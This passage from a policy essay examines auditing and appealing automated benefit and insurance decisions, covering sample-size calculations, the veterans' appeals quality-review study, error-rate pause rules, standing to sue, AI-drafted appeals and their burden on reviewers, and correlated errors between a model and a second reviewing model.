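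A model can also get worse without any update, because the world changes. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may handle long COVID claims badly. A change log would show nothing unusual, so the agency would find the problem only by checking the model's decisions.

### Checking the refusals that nobody appealed

In the 1970s, the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings alone would not make government decisions accurate, and that agencies also needed a quality assurance system. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, cites him and complains that government processes still often lack even basic error checks. Marcus and Engstrom (2026) extend the argument to civil courts, where many people have no lawyer and cannot make good use of their procedural rights.

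A random audit can find errors in cases where nobody complained. In the benefits agency's usual month, 10% of the people it refuses appeal, which leaves 90,000 unappealed refusals. Suppose it expects about 5% of these to be wrong and wants to know the true figure to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of files to check is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²,

where p is the expected error rate (0.05) and E is the margin of error (0.01). This gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 files. When the sample is a noticeable part of the total, slightly fewer will do.

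| Unappealed refusals | Files to check | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,518 | 17% |
| 90,000 | 1,789 | 2% |
| 900,000 | 1,822 | 0.2% |
| 9,000,000 | 1,825 | 0.02% |

The number of files to audit barely grows as decisions increase, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many files the auditors read, not on what fraction of the total they read. At two hours a file, 1,789 files take 30 reviewers one month. If the agency triples its decisions, it needs 500 reviewers for appeals instead of 167, but still about 30 for the audit.

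This advantage holds only for a single overall rate. An agency that wants equally precise figures for ten groups may need ten samples. A sample can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one refusal in 1,000 harms 90 people a month, but there is about a one in six chance that the sample will include none of them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting and combining reports from people who have had problems with a system. These reports could reveal a rare fault but, like appeals, could not measure how common it was.

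Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. Consider the reviewer from the earlier example, who overturns 80% of wrong decisions and 15% of correct ones. If 5% of refusals are wrong, she will report that about 18% are. An agency that knew how often she errs could correct for this, but it would need to check about 13,600 files for the same precision. Audits therefore need more careful reviewers than appeals do, or two people reading each file.

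A careful auditor who only rereads the file may still lack the facts that matter, so the auditor has to contact the person. Anyone who reread Ruth's file at HMRC would have agreed that she seemed to have left. If HMRC had managed to settle the cases of 100 randomly chosen claimants before suspending thousands, it would have found that 61% were eligible, give or take 10 points.

### The veterans' appeals experiment

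Checking decisions does not necessarily improve them. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges hear appeals from American veterans denied benefits by the government. For nearly 15 years the Board picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time lawyers. A lawyer who found a legal error wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board said it wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases the courts sent back.

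Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, the review was the only systematic difference between the reviewed and unreviewed cases. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups, using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the reviews had worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and courts should have sent fewer of them back. The reviews had no appreciable effect on either. At least 30,000 of the cases must have been reviewed, so the comparison would almost certainly have detected a worthwhile improvement.

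Ho and colleagues think the programme probably failed by design. The Board used the same reviews to correct errors and to report its accuracy, so every error a lawyer recorded made the Board look less accurate. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. David Ames had run the Board's quality review office. Ho and Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board "no incentive to improve".

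The experiment could have missed one kind of benefit. If judges learned from the memos and wrote better decisions in all their cases, the unreviewed cases would have improved as well, and the comparison would show no difference. But there is little sign that the Board learned much. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that it had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors. It had also lost data, so GAO could not verify its accuracy rate for two of the four years examined. A federal court was sending back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. (As with the insurers, this is not an error rate for all decisions.)

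When auditors find a fault in a model, the agency can correct it once for everyone, whereas the Board had to persuade each judge separately. But the agency has to want to find the fault, and an agency that publishes its own accuracy rate has the same reason as the Board to overlook errors.

### An error rate that forces a pause

Caputo would have agencies state in advance what monitoring results will trigger a review. A stricter rule would have those results trigger a suspension. Before launch, the benefits agency could commit to suspending automated refusals if a monthly audit finds that more than 7% are wrong. The model could keep approving people during the pause, while staff decided the other applications. Officials would then have to justify resuming automated refusals, whereas normally critics have to show why officials should stop them.

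The agency has to choose the sample size and the limit together. If the true error rate is a steady 5% and auditors check only 400 files a month, chance alone will push the result above 7% about once every three years. With 1,825 files, this will almost never happen. If the true rate jumps to 10%, either sample will very probably reveal it in the first month.

Much cruder limits would have been enough in the worst cases. Robodebt's pilot results would have breached any reasonable limit, so the scheme would never have started. At HMRC, a UK-wide limit would have worked, but a separate one for Northern Ireland would have been better because the match was wrong even more often there.

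Pausing the model would suddenly leave staff at the benefits agency to decide roughly 100,000 applications a month that it would have refused. Officials who expect this will be tempted to set the limit too high or to classify errors as differences of opinion. An outside body should therefore approve the limit and count the errors. The limit should also be lower where a wrong refusal does more harm, so an agency that pays people's rent should have to pause sooner than one that issues fishing licences.

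### When judges should trust an audit

The third part of Caputo's proposal gives agencies a reason to audit their systems willingly. American judges have often deferred to agencies on technical questions because the agencies are the experts. Caputo would have judges defer only to agencies that have kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had an independent party confirm that they met the auditing standards. Judges would then presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable, but would be more sceptical of an agency that had skipped this work.

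Suppose one of the seasonal workers sues the benefits agency. Under Caputo's rule, she cannot win just by saying that nobody should trust software. The dossier would protect an agency that had been careful, but here it would help her case, because it records a shortage of seasonal workers in the training data and the agency never tested the model on them.

If she wins, the judge has to decide what happens to everyone else. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision a system has made could overwhelm an agency and leave millions of people in limbo, though he thinks it may be necessary when the system has systematically refused eligible people. The benefits agency's reviewers can reconsider about 10,000 cases a month. They would need more than ten months for all 104,000 of June's refusals, but only one for the 10,000 seasonal workers. If the agency had kept the old version of the model,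 it could find the 4,000 people refused because of the update in an afternoon. (Canada's 2023 directive required departments to keep every released version of proprietary software for this kind of reason.)

This arrangement depends on who does the auditing. Caputo suggests combining units inside each agency, outside bodies such as GAO and the inspectors general, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. The Board's experience suggests relying least on the internal units. A favourable audit can also make a bad system look respectable, much as Ben Green says human oversight can.

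Caputo says his proposal will have failed, and the dossier will be just "another sediment layer" of procedure, if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. The sampling example supports him on the volume of decisions, but more complex systems have more versions, more groups to compare and more ways to fail, all of which need checking. A single audit of the size described above for each of the 445 high-impact uses would keep about 1,100 people busy for a year. The American government could afford that, but not if every agency had to repeat its audits after each update.

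### Who may challenge a system

A dossier is of little use to someone whose case the courts will not hear. American federal courts hear only people with a concrete injury, and a system has usually not injured anyone before launch. Being wrongly flagged by a system may not count as a concrete injury either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and marked 8,185 people as possible matches. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 whose misleading reports had gone to businesses claim damages, but held that the other 6,332 had no standing because nobody outside the company had seen the label.

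The injury requirement prevents the people best placed to act early from bringing a challenge. It leaves the challenge to someone who has lost a benefit and needs it back. Once the agency pays her, she may have no case left. The Australian government ended the first Robodebt test case this way.

Dutch courts have been more open to such challenges. In 2020 a court in The Hague heard a case against SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. Civil-rights groups brought the case with a trade union's support, and none of them had to show that the system had wrongly flagged a particular person. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system.

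The argument against letting any interested group sue is that well-funded opponents could delay useful systems for years, adding to the procedural burden that Caputo wants to reduce. A narrower right to sue would avoid most of this. Claimants' associations and ombudsmen could ask a court to make the agency produce a missing dossier, complete an overdue audit or carry out a pause it had promised, but not to change a threshold just because they preferred a different one. An injured person could still challenge the rule itself, as Bushireddy did.

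### People already refused

A pause protects future applicants but doesn't help people the agency has already refused. If 5% of the 90,000 unappealed refusals are wrong, 4,500 people have wrongly lost their rent support that month. The auditors read 1,789 files and find about 89 of these people. The agency then knows roughly how many others it wrongly refused, but doesn't know who they are.

If the errors have a common cause, such as the June update, the agency can search for everyone affected and correct their cases together. If the causes are individual, such as mistyped incomes and lost payslips, it has nothing to search for. It could instead write to all 90,000 people, tell them the error rate from the audit and reopen the deadline for appeals. Many more than the usual 10% would probably appeal, and the agency would need enough reviewers to hear the appeals.

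## Using AI to file and decide appeals

If an agency invites 90,000 people to appeal, some still won't because they cannot face another form. Warris Bokhari, a doctor who used to work for a large American health insurer, thinks software can help them. He co-founded Claimable, which uses AI to write patients' appeals. He argues that because insurers have automated denials, patients should have AI that makes "appeals move as fast as denials do" (quoted in Claimable, 2026).

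Bokhari's proposal is about filing appeals. Software that helps people file gives reviewers more work. An institution could also use software to sort or summarise appeals for its reviewers, which should reduce their work, or to decide appeals in their place.

### Letters written by software

Claimable's software drafts an appeal by combining a patient's account of her illness and denial with clinical studies, her plan's rules and the law. The company says most patients finish in under 30 minutes. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* gives the price as $50 a case. To stop the software inventing sources, Claimable confines it to a curated library, so it handles only 28 conditions and 90 treatments. Counterforce Health offers a similar service free, although GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reports that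 the company plans to charge clinics according to the revenue they recover. Hospitals use such tools too. The Wellington Group's *How WVU Medicine Increased Clinical Appeal Capacity 5X* (2026), a vendor's press release, says a West Virginia health system produced 10,000 letters in six months and cut preparation time for each from over four hours to less than one.

The makers all report high success rates. The West Virginia hospitals won 72% of their appeals. IBTimes UK's *Claimable* gives Claimable's rate as over 85%, while WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* gives it as 75%. In its announcement, the company reports a rate above 80%, but only for "established conditions".

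None of these figures comes from a study with a comparison group. CareYaya's *AI Declares War on Denials with Neal Shah* compares Counterforce's success rate of over 70% with a national average of 40–50%, but the average covers different patients, treatments and insurers. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that patients of five large insurers won about half their appeals in 2025, and nine out of ten in some plans, where a success rate of 80% would be below average. Success rates have also been rising generally. Healthcare Dive reports that in New York State the share of appealed denials overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025.

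Claimable also chooses which treatments to cover, presumably favouring those where it expects to win, and it sends some letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as the appeals department. Even when a patient wins, the letter may not be the reason. A Pennsylvania woman got her medication on her third appeal, after Counterforce's software had written an 11-page letter. Her insurer said that a reviewer had overlooked her diagnosis and that AI had not influenced its final decision, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). The insurer had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, a short note pointing to the diagnosis might have worked just as well.

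Researchers have tested the quality of AI-written letters more than their results. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) had three commercial models write requests for treatment in 45 invented cases, and all three scored above 97% on average. The researchers detected no made-up clinical facts, but the letters lacked six kinds of administrative content. Those omissions could matter a great deal. An executive at one Illinois practice said that about 60% of the appeals it won were decided on administrative problems such as missing records (HEALTH CARE un-covered, *Half of Denials Get Reversed*).

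A fair test of an AI tool for filing appeals would offer it to a random half of a group of patients who had just been denied care, and compare how many in each half got the care. Comparing success rates among those who appealed would be misleading. Of every 1,000 denials in Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 115 and won about 93. Suppose a tool persuaded 700 patients to appeal and only half won. The success rate would fall from 81% to 50%, but 350 people would get their care instead of 93.

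### When almost everyone appeals

Claimable says more than 70% of patients referred to it submit an appeal. If the benefits agency's appeal share rose from 10% to 70%, the agency would receive 70,000 appeals a month and need about 1,167 reviewers instead of 167.

That assumes each appeal still takes two hours. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of British council lawyers, says complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and most are now around ten times that, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). In what may be the worst case, a health service employee used a chatbot to draft a 282-page employment claim with 67 allegations, then told the judge that he would rely on about a tenth of them but could not say which, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise*. The head of South Africa's financial ombudsman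 service, which now receives complaints of 150 pages or more, knows of no case in which AI improved a complainant's chances, according to iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*.

Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims* reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers, handled about 30,000 matters a year until 2023 and expected up to 55,000 in the year to June 2026. Its president mainly blames AI for the increase. The commission also has to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). This shows how fast a caseload can grow while funding shrinks, although these are new claims rather than appeals against automated decisions, and other causes may have contributed to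 the increase.

More appeals can even lead to fewer corrections. Suppose 20,000 of the benefits agency's 100,000 monthly refusals are wrong. At first 10,000 people appeal each month, 4,000 of them wrongly refused, and reviewers correct all 4,000 decisions. Then free software leads another 60,000 people to appeal, 12,000 of them wrongly refused. Now only 16,000 of the 70,000 appeals, or 23%, should succeed. If the agency still has 167 reviewers, who can decide about 10,000 appeals a month and take them in order of arrival, they will correct about 2,300 decisions a month, 1,700 fewer than before.

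This happens because the original appellants had stronger cases than average. If people had been giving up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their cases, reviewers would correct as many decisions as before, and only the queue would grow.

An institution cannot discard a submission just because a chatbot wrote it. Britain's Information Commissioner has told public authorities that an AI-drafted request for information is still a request. That seems right, since some people with poor English or a disability have no other way to put their case. From October 2026, the Fair Work Commission requires people to disclose their use of AI and check its output (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). Institutions could also replace the empty text box with a form that collects a few facts, one of the options in TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*. English courts discourage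 weak claims with fees that start at £35 (National Law Review, *Managing AI Complaints*), but a fee would also discourage some of the people free software is supposed to help.

### Limiting the load without reading the appeals

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a more elaborate solution, designed for patents, lawsuits and scientific papers, where AI lets anyone submit more and longer documents. If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers, they eventually can't keep up. At 30% annual growth, doubling the staff delays that point by only 2.6 years.

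Naito would therefore limit how much work reaches the reviewers, without judging whether any submission is any good. People who made that judgement would use up the time the scheme is meant to save, and software that made it would sometimes be wrong and could be gamed. The scheme has three parts:

1. A computer scores each submission from things it can count, such as pages and attachments. It divides each count by the median for past submissions, treats any result below one as one, and multiplies the results. (An institution can give some features more weight.)
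2. The institution caps the total hours that reviewers spend on submissions each week. Work they cannot finish waits until the next week.
3. A submission with a score above a threshold, or from someone who has used up a personal allowance, enters the queue only after the submitter has paid for it in time. In Naito's example she shows identification at an office and waits there for two hours, multiplied by the ratio of her score to the threshold.

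Suppose past benefit appeals had a median of two pages and four attachments, and the threshold is 5. A chatbot-written appeal with 20 pages and eight attachments scores 10 × 2 = 20, which is four times the threshold, so the claimant waits eight hours. Ruth writes only two pages but attaches the 24 documents she needed to answer more than 70 questions from HMRC, so she scores 1 × 6 = 6 and waits nearly two and a half hours.

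Naito includes several protections. A submission keeps its original filing date, so nobody misses a legal deadline by waiting. Urgent proceedings are exempt from the wait or get a priority lane, which the institution defines by formal case type. Staff who do not decide cases can waive the wait for people who could not bear it because of disability, distance or low income.

These protections would not be enough for a benefits appeal. Keeping a claimant's filing date preserves her right to a decision but does not pay her rent while she waits. Her case may also fall into an ordinary category even if she faces eviction next week. People also soon learn which type of application is fastest. In Britain, dismissed workers can ask for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep their wages coming until the hearing. Applications rose from about 20 a year nationally to about 20 a month at each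 regional office, and many judges believe AI caused the increase. As Naito acknowledges, rich submitters could also pay others to wait for them.

Naito offers the waiting rule mainly to show that such a scheme is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands. In simulations with assumed figures, the full scheme typically postponed overload by three years compared with strengthening review alone. The advantage mostly disappeared if submitters learned to beat the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. Limits on submissions per person were more dependable.

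Those limits would do little for the benefits agency, where 70,000 people each appeal once. An inventor chooses how many patents to apply for, but a claimant appeals because the agency refused her. The agency largely controls the number of possible appeals through its threshold, so it seems unfair to put the burden of the congestion on claimants. The cap on reviewers' hours would suit appeals better, because an overloaded agency would have to let a visible queue form instead of secretly cutting each review from two hours to 40 minutes.

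### Software that sorts the queue

Software could also help reviewers find the strongest cases in a long queue. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) suggests training a model to predict whether an insurance appeal deserves to succeed, so that regulators can deal with wrongful denials sooner. Suppose the benefits agency had such a model, and 60% of the 10,000 appeals it ranked highest were against wrong refusals. Reviewers who started with those would correct 6,000 decisions a month, compared with 2,300 if they took appeals in order of arrival.

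The other 60,000 appeals would wait, and reviewers would take next month's strong cases first. For someone near the bottom, the ranking would amount to a rejection that no person had made. By the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, the ranking might itself count as a decision. The agency could reduce the risk of such rejections by reserving a tenth of its reviewers' hours for appeals picked at random. If many of those succeeded, it would know that the model was ranking good cases too low.

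The same paper also suggests using the model to check the reviewers. If a reviewer rejects an appeal that the model rated as strong, a second person could read the file. The model would help catch human mistakes without deciding who gets a hearing.

Some British councils already use AI to summarise information for their staff. A summary of a 150-page complaint could save a caseworker hours, but it might leave out a crucial sentence, and a caseworker who read only the summary would not know it was missing.

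### When a second model reviews the first

Software could decide appeals in seconds. EU law does not let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone, but the main argument for doing so is reasonable. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* points out that human reviewers of insurance claims also make frequent errors, so a machine reviewer only has to be better than they are.

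*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested how well AI can apply coverage rules. The researchers wrote 222 cases based on South Korea's reimbursement rules for drugs for three gynaecological cancers, and three specialists and a nurse checked the cases. Using the official guideline, six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each classified every case three times as eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine. The majority answer counted.

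Overall, the models were right in 77.9% to 88.7% of cases. They correctly identified 86.5% to 98.6% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those that were impossible to determine. This weakness would matter in appeals, where people often lose because a document is missing. A good reviewer asks for the missing document instead of guessing. Newer models would probably do better, but the test cases were tidy, used a single guideline, and didn't involve challenges to an earlier decision.

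All six models, which came from three companies, did worst on the same kind of case. This suggests that an agency cannot get an independent opinion just by buying its second model from another company, although the results do not show that the models failed on the same individual cases.

A second model's accuracy says little about how many of the first model's mistakes it will catch. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the two models, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. When there are only two possible answers, the share of cases in which both models are wrong is

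e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose each model is wrong in 10% of cases.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | First model's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% of cases | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The second model is 90% accurate in every row, so an agency that published only that figure would not show whether its appeals were useful or worthless. The agency could find out by taking a sample of cases that people had carefully investigated, picking out the ones the first model got wrong, and counting how many of those the second model got right.

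An agency can make the errors less correlated by giving the second model different data, asking the person for evidence, or applying a different model or rule. For Ruth, the evidence matters most, because any model given only the airline records would probably classify her as having left the country. The original program might clear her if it could also take account of her school letter. A different rule would help if the program misinterpreted the records, for example by treating one missing flight as proof of emigration.

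HMRC's payroll check was a simple automated review of this kind. It used information that the original match had not used, and it did not need advanced AI. Checking evidence from the claimant is harder to automate because AI can forge a payslip or a school letter, but software could check the document with the employer or school.

Institutions may care more about deciding appeals quickly than about reviewing them independently. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group describe software that could request care, approve or deny the request, appeal a denial and review the appeal. The filings do not show that the company uses such software. If it did, and the software's parts shared data and criteria, the appeal would mostly repeat the original decision.

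### Who gets a person

If software handles most appeals, human attention may go to people with influence. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase for elites' ability to avoid automated systems and deal with a person instead. Her clearest example is Meta's cross-check programme, which in 2020 covered 5.8 million prominent accounts, fewer than 0.25% of users. If Meta's systems flagged a post by one of these users, up to four levels of human reviewers could consider it before Meta took it down. When the footballer Neymar posted sexual images of someone without her consent, users viewed them more than 56 million times before Meta removed them. Moderators had 30 to 150 seconds to review each post by an ordinary user.

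Meta did not have enough reviewers even for these prominent users. According to internal documents, up to 90% of the posts in the cross-check queue never reached a person. When reviewers run out of time, the default action determines who suffers. The unreviewed posts stayed online, which helped the prominent users, but a benefits claimant whose appeal nobody reads remains without money.

AI can also help people get human attention. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes Donald Grant, a Californian with a damaged spinal cord who wanted his insurer to cover a surgeon outside its network. With AI help from Claimable, he sent an 11-page appeal to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group and copied state officials and two reporters. It demanded that a person decide his case, with no algorithm involved. The insurer approved the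 surgery. This tactic works only while few people use it, because a chief executive cannot read 10,000 such letters a month.

The strongest reply to Lévesque's concern is that most people do not get a human review now. Millions of patients never appeal a denial, and without a prompt machine review, they may realistically get no review at all.

Even when a human review is available, a worse machine can do more good if it is much faster. Suppose the benefits agency has wrongly refused 1,000 people. Human reviewers would correct 80% of these decisions after a two-year wait, while software would correct half of them on the first day. If everyone would have received the benefit for three years, the people who rely on human review go without it for a total of 2,200 years, and those who rely on software go without it for 1,500. For benefits that last longer than about five years and four months,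 the human review is better, because it leaves fewer mistakes in place permanently. (This ignores back pay and people who wrongly win their appeals.)

An agency can combine the two by letting software grant appeals and having human reviewers decide the rest. If the reviewers still correct 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them, the total for a three-year benefit falls to 1,100 years.

People may insist on that second stage even if it corrects few errors. The job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued human re-review about as much at low error rates as at high ones. But the experiment compared human re-review with none, so it did not test whether people would prefer a machine's answer tomorrow to a person's in six months. A similar experiment could easily test this.

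The second stage would need a large staff. Suppose software immediately grants 8,000 of the agency's 70,000 monthly appeals, and half of the other 62,000 people ask for a human reviewer. The agency would need about 517 reviewers, which is fewer than half the 1,167 it would need without the software but still three times as many as it has. If it cannot hire them all, it could at least start with the people whom waiting would harm most, as Medicare did when it moved patients ahead of hospitals, instead of those who know how to reach the chief executive.
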